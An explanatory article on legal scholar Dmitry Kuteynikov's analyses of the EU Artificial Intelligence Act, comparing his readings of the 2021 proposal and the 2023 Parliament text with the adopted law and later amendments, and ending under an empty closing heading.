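# Dmitry Kuteynikov on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, from the 2021 draft to the 2024 law

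## Kuteynikov's first reading: the Commission's 2021 proposal

Dmitry Kuteynikov is a Russian legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 and 2023 he published three co-authored studies dealing with the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act while the EU institutions were still drafting it. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

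In 2022 Kuteynikov was an associate professor of constitutional and municipal law at Kutafin Moscow State Law University. By 2023 he had moved to a laboratory for social and legal approaches to AI and robotics at Tyumen State University in western Siberia. Osman Izhaev, who co-wrote all three texts, made the same move. Sergey Zenin, director of Tyumen's Institute of State and Law, and Valerian Lebedev, a professor in Kuteynikov's Moscow department, also co-wrote the 2022 works.

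The four compared AI regulation in the EU, the United States, China and Russia in a Russian-language article, *Ключевые подходы к правовому регулированию использования систем искусственного интеллекта* (2022), whose English title in the journal is *Key approaches to the legal regulation of artificial intelligence*. Their 130-page Russian-language monograph, *Искусственный интеллект и право* ("Artificial Intelligence and Law", 2022), repeats the article's pages on the EU almost word for word, then adds the policy options behind the proposal, the objections of the EU's data protection authorities and a long treatment of transparency. The third text, *Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Kuteynikov and Izhaev, 2023), is in English, covers only the EU law and is based on the version that the European Parliament had amended.

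The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. Negotiators for the three institutions reached a deal that December. The Parliament and Council adopted the law in 2024, two years later than the monograph's authors had expected. Both 2022 works therefore deal only with the Commission's proposal.

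A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity. The 2021 proposal used the term "user" instead, which is easily mistaken for "consumer". A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, the employer who buys it is a deployer, and the applicant is neither. Kuteynikov and Izhaev took the change from "user" to "deployer" as a sign that lawmakers meant businesses that use AI systems in their products. Their reading is narrower than the definition, because the employer in the example is a deployer even though it sells nothing with AI in it.

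The risk-based approach sets legal duties according to how much a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. A spam filter and a tool that advises a judge may use similar techniques, but their risk depends on what each is for.

### The options the Commission weighed

Before drafting, the Commission compared several ways of regulating AI, and set out the comparison in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff document of the same date as the proposal. Kuteynikov and colleagues summarise the options in the monograph. They announce four and list five, because one is a variant of another:

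- Option 1: a single EU act with voluntary certification.
- Option 2: separate rules for each sector, made as the need arises.
- Option 3: a comprehensive EU act resting on proportionality and the risk-based approach.
- Option 3+: the same act, plus voluntary codes of ethics for systems that are not high-risk.
- Option 4: a comprehensive EU act with mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk.

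The Commission chose option 3+. The only reason the monograph gives is that the choice took account of expert discussions, which explains little. The list of options makes the logic clearer. Certification under option 1 would have bound only the firms that volunteered, and sectoral rules would have left gaps between sectors. Option 4 would have put a spam filter under the same regime as a tool for judges. Option 3+ limits binding requirements to dangerous uses and offers everyone else a voluntary code, so the "plus" adds no legal duty.

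Sectoral regulation had already begun in Europe. Belgium had issued a royal decree on testing automated vehicles in 2018, Lithuania had allowed cars to drive without a driver present, and Denmark had required its largest companies to report on their data ethics policy or explain why they had none. Kuteynikov and colleagues cite these laws and expect member states to revise their legislation once the EU act is in place. As the European Audiovisual Observatory pointed out when the proposal appeared, a regulation applies directly across the EU. States would have to appoint authorities to enforce it and remove conflicting rules, but they would not have to write its content into national law, as they would with a directive.

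The act's scope also depended on its definition of AI. The 2021 proposal covered software that pursues goals set by people, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and uses at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex named machine learning, methods based on logic and knowledge, and statistical methods including search and optimisation, so the definition included a good deal of ordinary software. Kuteynikov and colleagues call it fairly broad but like its construction, because the Commission could update the annex without a lengthy legislative procedure. They similarly advise against putting a closed list of techniques in a statute, and suggest that executive bodies or other competent organisations keep a register instead. In 2023 the Parliament's text defined AI by its general attributes and listed no techniques.

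### Three risk classes and a missing fourth

In the article, Kuteynikov and colleagues divide AI systems under the proposal into unacceptable, high and low risk. The law would ban systems of unacceptable risk because their use violates values the EU recognises. The only examples the article gives are manipulative techniques that act on people against their will and exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children, the elderly or people with psychological disorders.

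High-risk systems may enter the European market only after meeting a set of requirements. Classification depends on a system's function and intended purpose. Under product safety law, an AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product that an outside body must already check before sale, as with many medical devices. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in an annex to the proposal, which names uses that can affect human rights. Kuteynikov and his co-authors mention law enforcement, the administration of justice and the safeguarding of democracy. These examples all involve the exercise of public power, which makes the class look more remote from business than it is, since the annex also covers assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants.

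The requirements amount to continuous risk management. Providers must identify and evaluate risks, test the system during development and before use, and train it on data that are relevant, representative, correct and complete. The monograph covers the articles in more detail. Providers must prepare technical documentation before the system reaches the market. The system must log events automatically so its operation can be traced, and come with instructions that state its limits. The people who oversee it must be able to override its output or halt it with a stop button, and must be aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's answer.

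Kuteynikov and his co-authors write that low-risk systems need no regulation, though developers may follow a code of ethics if they wish. This is wrong, because Article 52 of the proposal set separate transparency duties for systems that might mislead people, whether or not they were high-risk. Providers had to design chatbots so that people would know they were dealing with a machine, unless it was obvious. Anyone using a system to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits had to tell those exposed to it. Anyone publishing a deepfake, meaning generated images, audio or video that resemble real people or events, had to label it. The European Parliamentary Research Service accordingly counted four levels of risk in the draft, with "limited" risk between high and low.

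The article does not mention these duties. The monograph mentions them in a later chapter on transparency, but there Kuteynikov and colleagues introduce the proposal as regulating only high-risk systems. A reader would conclude that an ordinary customer-service chatbot was subject to no obligations, although the duty to disclose was written with such systems in mind. Kuteynikov and Izhaev corrected the scheme in 2023 by listing limited-risk systems as a separate group.

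### Wide protection, heavy requirements

Kuteynikov and colleagues judge the proposal by two aims they think a legislator has, respect for human rights and the growth of innovation, where pursuing one can hinder the other. They count its breadth as a strength, since the test is the threat to a person's rights and citizens are therefore protected in every field where AI is used. But they think this breadth also creates a weakness, because too many requirements for those who develop, distribute and use AI could seriously slow the industry and ultimately harm citizens, at least economically.

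They give no cost estimate to support the second half of this verdict, and no example of a product that a firm would abandon. The claim also fits poorly with their own description of the classes, in which low-risk systems carry no binding duties. The burden therefore depends on how much of the industry falls into the high-risk class, which they do not estimate. The worry is reasonable for a small company selling recruitment software, but much less so for the sector as a whole.

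The rest of the article compares the EU with the United States and China. Kuteynikov and his co-authors find no general AI law in the United States and take this to be a deliberate policy of making rules as problems arise. Bills mentioning AI rose from 50 in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 175 in the next, but only seven became law, on unrelated subjects. Meanwhile the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, applied older statutes. It made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete improperly used photographs and the facial recognition models built from them. They see a low threshold for entering the US market, and a risk that many people will be harmed before adequate rules exist. China, in their account, has ambitious state plans and puts new technology into public use faster than either the EU or the US, with private companies and local authorities doing most of the work. They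 also describe a Chinese state that keeps almost unlimited room to intervene in companies and uses innovation to build a single system of control over society. Of the three, the EU is the one that tries to set the conditions before harm occurs. The comparison describes 2021 and early 2022, and is more useful as an outline of each government's general approach to regulation than as a guide to current law.

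### Double regulation and the GDPR

More specifically, the authors also object that the AI Act could in practice lead to double regulation, because a firm that complied with it would still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They make this point in one sentence of the article and do not develop it in the monograph.

The best way to test it is against the views of the bodies that apply data protection law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. On 18 June 2021 they published the EDPB-EDPS *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on the Commission's proposal. They confirm the premise that the act would complement the GDPR without replacing any of it. A high-risk system could pass every check and carry the CE mark,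 which shows that a product meets EU rules, and still be unlawful to use if the processing of personal data behind it had no legal basis.

But the two laws mostly place different duties on different people. The AI Act regulates products and places most duties on their providers. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and places its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how the processing happens. If a company builds a facial recognition system that an airport operates, the company assesses the system's risks in general terms before selling it. The airport, as controller, then has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines its particular use of the system, including the cameras and passengers involved. The EDPB and EDPS regard both steps as necessary, because a provider cannot foresee every use. The GDPR does not apply to AI systems that process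 no personal data.

The two assessments do overlap in some narrower circumstances. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is both provider and controller, so it has to do both. Classification as high-risk under the AI Act also creates a presumption of high risk under the GDPR wherever personal data are involved, so the same classification triggers both procedures. Firms might also answer to two regulators, which the authorities wanted to prevent by becoming the supervisors under the AI Act themselves. A critic of heavy regulation would hardly have welcomed their other remedy, which was to write GDPR compliance into the requirements for high-risk systems and have an outside auditor check it before a system could carry the CE mark.

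The monograph itself contains another argument against the complaint. In the chapter on transparency, Kuteynikov and colleagues conclude that the GDPR, read literally, does not require organisations to tell people in detail how an algorithm reached a decision about them. Its main rule on automated decisions covers only those made without any human involvement, so an organisation can often avoid it by having an employee formally take part. They say the GDPR is not the act that should fully govern the transparency of algorithms, and they look to the AI Act to do so. If they are right, the AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR.

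It is doubtful that the 2021 proposal would have filled this gap. The monograph credits the European approach with giving people a full opportunity to learn the reasons for decisions about them. Yet the proposal required instructions and explanations for high-risk systems to go to the "user", meaning the bank or the employer. The EDPB and EDPS called the omission of affected individuals a blind spot and asked for explicit rights and remedies. The adopted law added a right to an explanation for some decisions. It also reduced the duplication slightly by requiring deployers to use the provider's documentation when they prepare their data protection assessment. "Double regulation" is thus a fair description of paperwork and supervision in some firms, but Kuteynikov and his co-authors do not show that the two laws impose the same duty twice, or duties that conflict.

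### The "undisputed" bans

Kuteynikov and colleagues write that the category of banned systems gives rise to no disputes, whereas the high-risk category is interesting because it is ambiguous. Their article does not cite the joint opinion, which had by then been public for months and whose authors disputed the bans at length.

The monograph summarises the opinion in a dozen points. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the bans were too narrow. The proposal prohibited manipulation only where it caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and they thought such conditions limited the ban so much that it "could turn out to be meaningless in practice". Social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits, was banned only for public authorities and those acting for them. The two bodies wanted all social scoring banned, because social media and cloud companies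 hold enough data to do it too. The adopted law does cover private companies.

The authorities responded most strongly to the provisions on biometric identification. The proposal restricted the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with a list of exceptions. The authorities argued that identifying protesters from recordings afterwards can deter people from political protest just as much, and that a private security firm's cameras are as intrusive as those of the police. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, gait and voice. In their opinion, they went further than the monograph's list and also sought to prohibit most emotion recognition and the use of AI to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime.

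The article probably makes this remark because its only examples of banned systems are the manipulative ones, and few people defend software that exploits children. Its account of the EU omits social scoring and police biometrics, which were the subjects of the dispute, although its section on China mentions that country's social rating system.

The monograph repeats the remark with a qualification, saying that the banned category now raises no disputes except over the concern that authorities might apply it too broadly in practice and so hold back innovation. Kuteynikov and colleagues report the opposite objection shortly afterwards but do not discuss the two together. Both could be true, since vague wording can let some harmful systems through and catch some harmless ones. But they give no example of a useful system that the bans threatened, which they would have needed to show that overreach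 was the more likely danger.

The monograph treats risks to groups similarly. The EDPB and EDPS observed that parts of the proposal left out harm to groups and to society as a whole, such as discrimination against a group or pressure on people who express political opinions in public. The monograph reports this observation and calls it worthy of attention. But its conclusions on the EU praise the risk-based approach, in the same terms as the article, for taking the threat to human rights as its main criterion, and do not return to the point about groups.

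## Bans, high-risk systems and checks: the Parliament's 2023 text

Kuteynikov and Izhaev returned to the AI Act in an article published on 31 October 2023, after the Parliament had rewritten much of the Commission's proposal. The article goes through the Parliament's version group by group, from banned systems to low-risk ones. It came out less than six weeks before the negotiators reached a deal, so the comparisons below with the adopted law are not from the article.

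### What counts as an AI system

The Commission, the Council and the Parliament each defined AI differently. The Commission's definition covered software made with techniques listed in an annex. The Council named the techniques in the definition itself, which required a system to use machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge to infer how to reach its objectives. The Parliament's definition covered any machine-based system, whatever its technique, that operates with some autonomy and generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence physical or virtual environments.

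Kuteynikov and Izhaev prefer the Parliament's approach. They would define AI by attributes such as the tasks it performs, the human role in setting them, its autonomy and its capacity to learn. Such a definition still works when engineers invent a new method, and technical standards or executive acts can deal with particular technologies. It also resembles the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which many governments already used. Their position had changed only slightly since 2022, when they praised the Commission's annex, because both times they wanted to keep detail that would soon go out of date out of the statute.

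They acknowledge that the Parliament's broad definition covers many programs that have nothing to do with neural networks. The adopted law also defines AI by attributes, but more narrowly. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an explanatory paragraph preceding the articles, identifies the ability to infer as a key characteristic of AI and excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people. It then names the Council's two families of techniques as ways to enable inference.

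Under the exclusion, a script that rejects every job applicant with less than three years' experience is not AI if a person wrote the rule, but a model that learned the same cut-off from past hiring decisions is AI, even though the rejected applicants would notice no difference.

### The bans and the word "subliminal"

As Kuteynikov and Izhaev read it, the Parliament's ban on manipulation applied only if a system influenced a person subliminally or manipulated them deliberately, the person made an uninformed decision, and substantial harm followed. Citing the legal scholar R. Neuwirth, they argue that the 2021 proposal was too narrow because it covered only physical or psychological harm, while AI can also do social, cultural and financial damage. The recitals of the adopted Act also list societal and economic harm that AI may cause.

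Their main objection is that the draft did not explain "subliminal". They give the example of smart glasses, which can openly show pictures and play music while covertly reading the wearer's emotions from eye movements, heartbeat, skin conductivity and electrical brain activity. An authority would struggle to establish that the glasses had used a subliminal technique and that it had significantly distorted the wearer's behaviour. They want the law to define the term and clarify when such techniques are legal.

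The example illustrates a problem of proof better than a problem of definition. Reading someone's pulse is covert, but it influences nobody until the glasses use the reading to choose what to show, and the wearer can see what they show. Defining "subliminal" would not settle such a case. The text's alternative condition, deliberate manipulation, fits the case better, so the missing definition matters less than they suggest.

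The adopted *Article 5* has the same structure. It prohibits "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" alongside purposeful manipulation, but the law still does not define subliminal techniques. On 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, the Commission published guidelines with explanations and examples. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator.

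The next ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability to change people's behaviour in ways that cause substantial harm. An example would be a program that finds confused elderly people and persuades them to take ruinous loans. Kuteynikov and Izhaev first describe the ban correctly, but then wrongly restate it as a ban on using AI to classify people by legally protected sensitive attributes. A system can classify people without trying to change what they do, as when a camera system guesses passers-by's religion from their faces.

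The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists the exploitation of vulnerabilities and biometric categorisation as separate bans. The ban on categorisation covers only deducing certain protected characteristics from biometric data, and other biometric categorisation is legal but high-risk. Kuteynikov and Izhaev do not mention categorisation anywhere else in their list of bans, so they probably treated the two bans as one.

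Several of the Parliament's other bans went further than the adopted law:

- **Live identification:** The Parliament prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The adopted ban covers only its use for law enforcement.
- **Emotion recognition:** The Parliament prohibited it in policing, border control, education and the workplace. The adopted ban covers only education and the workplace.
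- **Recorded footage:** The Parliament prohibited remote biometric identification from recordings unless a court authorised it in connection with a crime. The Commission's list of banned practices no longer includes this.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev report that human rights organisations were dissatisfied even with the Parliament's compromise and wanted tighter limits on AI in policing, migration control and national security. The negotiators instead loosened the limits in all three areas.

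The article recommends that legislators set clear criteria for banning a system, so that developers know the limits and authorities cannot apply them arbitrarily, but it proposes no such criteria. A more recent ban illustrates how much drafting they can take. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system is meant for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A long recital deals with cartoons, medical images, virtual fitting rooms and changes of background. Someone must still judge which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

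The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They support the 2023 article's warning that changes in technology would force lawmakers to revise the risk categories often.

### A condition on the high-risk class

Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. In the Parliament's text, Annex II listed EU product laws and Annex III listed eight areas of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment. The adopted law has the same two lists, but the first is now Annex I because the annex listing techniques was removed.

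Under the 2021 proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Parliament added a condition that the system also had to pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, a significant risk to the environment also counted. The eight areas in Annex III remained, but a provider could now argue that its system in one of them was not high-risk. Kuteynikov and Izhaev welcome the condition as "a major step towards liberalising business requirements" and write that it has significantly reduced the number of high-risk systems. They give no figures, and nobody had yet applied the condition. They also don't ask what makes a risk "significant", although they had asked a similar question about "subliminal".

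The adopted law made the condition more concrete. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use escapes the high-risk class if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
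- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. The European Commission takes the view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that there is no separate test of how risky the system is. It also wants providers to interpret the four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

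None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

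Kuteynikov and Izhaev expected the Commission to clarify the classification at least six months before the law took effect, which would give authorities time to avoid excessive demands. The adopted Article 6, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines. The Commission missed the deadline and did not put its draft out for consultation until May.

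### A CV-screening tool under the three texts

Suppose a company sells software that compares CVs with a job description, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the five with the highest scores. The software learned to score from past hiring decisions, and the recruiter can overrule it.

Under the 2021 proposal, the tool is a high-risk AI system because machine learning is on the list of techniques and recruitment is on the list of uses. Its provider therefore has to meet all the requirements for that class.

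Under the Parliament's 2023 text, the tool still counts as AI and recruitment is still on the list, but the provider can now argue that the risk is not significant because a person makes the final decision. An applicant might reply that a recruiter with 400 CVs will never open the ones at the bottom. The applicant would probably win, since losing access to work is a serious harm, but the condition as Kuteynikov and Izhaev describe it still allows the dispute.

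The 2024 law leaves a provider very little room to argue that a tool for scoring job applicants is not high-risk. Scoring applicants is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and it is also profiling, so the tool is high-risk whatever the provider thinks of the danger. The Commission's draft guidelines classify an almost identical product as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters may override its recommendations. A provider cannot avoid the classification by having a person approve the result, or by splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

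Software that only converted CVs into a common format, or sorted degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight, could avoid the high-risk classification because the Commission would regard the task as preparatory. The provider would still have to document and register the software.

So the liberalisation that Kuteynikov and Izhaev welcomed does not help this provider. It may do little for many others, because many of the uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people, such as marking exams or scoring borrowers. The exemptions mainly suit software that handles the clerical work around such decisions.

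### Who does the checking

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment. The provider either does this itself, under internal control, or has a notified body, an outside organisation authorised for the purpose, assess its quality management and technical documentation. Kuteynikov and Izhaev expected outside assessments to be rare. A provider would need one only where the relevant technical standards or specifications did not apply, but could also choose one voluntarily.

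They approve of this arrangement as favourable to business and innovation. They argue that a voluntary outside assessment would give a firm a competitive advantage, because a public agency would have guaranteed the product's safety to consumers. This is an overstatement, because notified bodies are often private companies, and they certify that a product meets the requirements, which is less than a guarantee that it is safe.

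The incentive did not survive in any case. The Omnibus confirms that notified bodies currently assess only the biometric systems in Annex III. A body may assess only the types of system it is designated to assess, and the official list of types has no entry for recruitment. The seller of the CV tool therefore cannot get an official certificate under the AI Act, though it can hire a private auditor.

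Kuteynikov and Izhaev also report the work of J. Mökander and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that effective verification requires an external, independent audit based on ethical principles. In 2022 Mökander and others complained that the draft did not explain in detail how to carry out a conformity assessment. A study of an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca then found that the main difficulties were ordinary management problems. For large language models, Mökander and co-authors proposed separate audits of the management, the model and its applications.

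The AstraZeneca finding is a problem for supporters of internal control, because if the trouble lies in how a firm is run, the managers responsible will often be the ones who sign off the assessment. Kuteynikov and Izhaev do not address this. They support internal control for the vast majority of high-risk systems, but add that some of the most powerful systems and foundation models (models trained on broad data for many tasks) may eventually need independent audits and licensing.

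The two positions are compatible, but the high-risk class ties danger to a system's purpose, while the call for audits ties it to capability. A technically simple CV-screening tool can repeat the same error across thousands of applications. The article does not explain why capability should determine who does the checking when purpose determines almost everything else.

Internal control also depends on usable standards. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard (one published in the EU's Official Journal), the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The lack of instructions, already a complaint in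 2022, had become a practical obstacle to applying the law.

### The postponed start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The stated reasons were that standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I.

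Systems already on the market by then do not have to meet the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. If the provider first sells the CV tool in November 2027, for example, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. This gives firms a reason to launch early, although those that change their software often may not benefit for long. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

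Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. She thinks the requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, as Kuteynikov and his co-authors worried in 2022. Her description is fair for the seller of the CV tool, who faces largely the same requirements sixteen months later. It fits machinery makers less well. The Omnibus stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people.

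### Disclosure and warnings

The transparency duties for limited-risk systems started on time, on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking its output as artificial.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev found more duties in the Parliament's version than in the 2021 proposal. Besides telling people that they were dealing with AI, providers had to explain what the system was allowed to do, what control humans had over it, who made the final decision and how to challenge it. Emotion recognition required consent to the processing of biometric data. Deepfakes needed a label unless they were obviously artistic or humorous. Article 50 of the adopted law keeps the basic duties to disclose and label, but not the longer list of explanations.

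Kuteynikov and Izhaev consider disclosure insufficient. They cite research by P. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), who found that priming people's beliefs about an AI system can make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. They argue that if advertising can make people less cautious in this way, the law should require companies to write understandable rules of use that warn of possible harm, and to put similar warnings in the interface. The research supports their concern about advertising better than it supports their proposal, because it does not show that people read instructions. On-screen warnings at the moment of use seem more promising than written rules.

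The adopted law did not include it. Article 50 does not require providers to warn that a chatbot's advice may cause harm. The instructions for high-risk systems still go to the deployer, so in the CV example the employer receives them, not the applicant.

The Parliament's text also set out general principles for all AI systems, such as human oversight, privacy and fairness. Kuteynikov and Izhaev rightly say that these principles created no direct legal duties. Article 4 of the adopted law does place one duty on every provider and deployer. It originally required them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the Omnibus reduced this to taking measures that support such understanding, with no set level to reach. The duty covers employees and others who operate AI on a firm's behalf, so it does not help the consumers whom Kuteynikov and Izhaev wanted companies to warn.

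## Foundation models and enforcement: his proposals and the adopted law

The Commission built its 2021 proposal around systems with a specific purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many tasks, do not fit this scheme. The Parliament's text distinguished them from "general purpose AI systems", which people can adapt to many applications that the systems were not specifically designed for. For example, GPT-4 is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a system that runs on such models.

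Both came into wide use only at the end of 2022, and Kuteynikov and Izhaev point out that the Commission's text gave regulators no means of controlling how either reached the market. The central argument of their 2023 article is that sorting AI by risk alone cannot solve this problem.

### The argument from paid access

The draft placed its duties mainly on whoever puts a system on the market. But the most powerful and popular models belong to private companies, which charge other businesses for access through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. These customers do not get the full source code, the training data or the computing infrastructure, and Kuteynikov and Izhaev add that they cannot improve or adjust the model. They are therefore responsible for a product whose most important part they can neither inspect nor repair.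 Kuteynikov and Izhaev conclude that the law should set requirements for every stage of the life cycle, which they divide into development, deployment and application.

They overstate one premise. A few lines earlier they write that companies also sell "customisation", and a customer can often fine-tune a model (train it further on the customer's own examples) without seeing its inner workings. Their argument still holds, because the customer does not learn from fine-tuning what the original developer trained the model on.

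Izhaev and Kuteynikov (2024) gave better evidence the following year in *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability*, a Russian-language article. They cite a study by D. Widder and D. Nafus of 27 engineers and academics working in the AI industry, most of whom thought following their organisation's guidelines on responsible AI was somebody else's job. If several firms contribute to one product, each can assume that another has checked it.

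The law could still regulate at the point of sale and extend the duty there to the model, because a company that sells access to a model is also supplying a product. The adopted law does this in Articles 51 to 56, which apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models", including those who offer them through an API. Its definition excludes models used for research, development and prototyping before release, so a developer that keeps a powerful model in its own laboratory can stay largely outside these articles. Rules on development might have closed this gap.

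Kuteynikov and Izhaev also want duties to vary with autonomy. They expected that within a few years foundation models would make possible autonomous agents that carry out tasks for a person, including legally significant ones such as ordering goods or accepting a contract. They were right about the products, which companies now sell widely. A footnote mentions a 2022 Chinese white paper that proposed sorting AI systems into three groups by autonomy and three by risk, but Kuteynikov and Izhaev propose no levels of their own.

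They do list measures that a finer classification would allow. Some systems and foundation models would have to go through a regulatory sandbox, a trial environment supervised by an authority, before release. Others would need an independent audit, and others only an internal assessment. The law could also make internal ethical standards and risk management a condition of sale. But without a rule for matching these measures to risk, stage and autonomy, a developer could not work out which ones applied to it.

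The adopted law has no separate class for agents. Autonomy is one of the factors the Commission may consider when it decides whether a model poses a "systemic risk". Otherwise, the duties that apply to an agent depend on its purpose, as with any other system.

### One chatbot under four texts

Suppose a travel agency builds a customer-service chatbot on a model that it reaches through another company's API. Kuteynikov and Izhaev distinguish the three drafts by where they put additional duties. The Commission had none beyond the general risk classes. The Council added duties for general-purpose systems, and the Parliament added them for foundation models but left general-purpose systems under the general rules. For the two companies, the drafts and the final law work out roughly as follows:

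| Text | The model company | The travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | No duties specific to general-purpose models | Make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine |
| Council, 2022 | An adapted version of the high-risk requirements, unless its instructions rule out all high-risk uses | The same |
| Parliament, 2023 | The duties in Article 28b, with extra ones for generative AI | The same, with fuller explanations |
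| Adopted law, 2024 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, with further duties for systemic risk | The same as in 2021, and mark the generated text as artificial |

Article 28b was the Parliament's main addition. In Kuteynikov and Izhaev's summary, it required the model company to reduce possible harm, use vetted data, make the model safe and predictable throughout its life cycle, and keep the technical documents for at least ten years after release. Because this model generates text, the company also had to disclose details of the copyrighted material in its training data. They write that the company had to build the model so that nobody could use it for infringing purposes. That is stricter than the Parliament's text, which required adequate safeguards against unlawful output.

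They see Article 28b as making up for a risk-based approach that applied only at market entry. But they also say that a model had to meet the article's requirements before entering the market. The Parliament had therefore done more to move the duty up the supply chain than to extend it across the life cycle.

The division of duties matters more if the agency adapts its chatbot to screen job applicants. Under all four texts, the agency would then normally become the provider of a high-risk system and would be responsible for the accuracy of a model it cannot inspect. The adopted law helps by requiring the model company to tell such customers about the model's capabilities and limits.

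In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The travel agency is an integrator when it builds the chatbot and a deployer when it uses it. It could also become a model provider by retraining the model heavily enough. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used for the original training, far beyond the agency's budget.

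### How close companies were, and how to group them

Kuteynikov and Izhaev cite a Stanford University study to show that the Parliament's requirements were realistic. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from the Parliament's text. They scored ten companies and research groups on the 12 they could assess from public information, giving up to four points for each, for a maximum of 48. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21, according to Tech Brew (2023).

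The article puts compliance at 25% to 75%. The upper figure is right, but three providers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic) scored below 25%. The article also presents the study as a sign that developers were already taking the draft's requirements into account. The Stanford researchers published their scores the day after the Parliament's vote, so the scores mostly reflect what companies were doing for their own reasons.

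The authors' other point, that companies could feasibly meet most or all of the requirements, has more support. A provider that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on every requirement would have scored 42 out of 48. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that their 12 requirements leave out some of the most substantive ones, and that the scores therefore understate how hard full compliance would be. The Parliament's text also required providers to explain which risks they had failed to reduce and why, and none of the ten did so.

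The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted to divide providers into tiers. In *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), it counted more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, which would have the fewest duties. About 14 providers of general-purpose models would have more, and about ten providers of cutting-edge models would have the most. Six companies were in both of these last two groups. The top tier's duties included internal and external audits, regular contact with the AI Office (a new EU body) and full transparency. The tiers depended on how general a model's capabilities were, with the computing power used in training as a stand-in until someone found a better measure.

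Kuteynikov and Izhaev object that this scheme has too few groups and relies too much on the current state of technology. The first objection is weak, since the draft's own risk-based approach has only four groups and they do not say how many would be enough. The second is stronger, because a fixed amount of computing power becomes a less useful measure of a model as training methods improve. The Future Society had addressed this by proposing to update the measure over time.

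### The five proposals and what became of them

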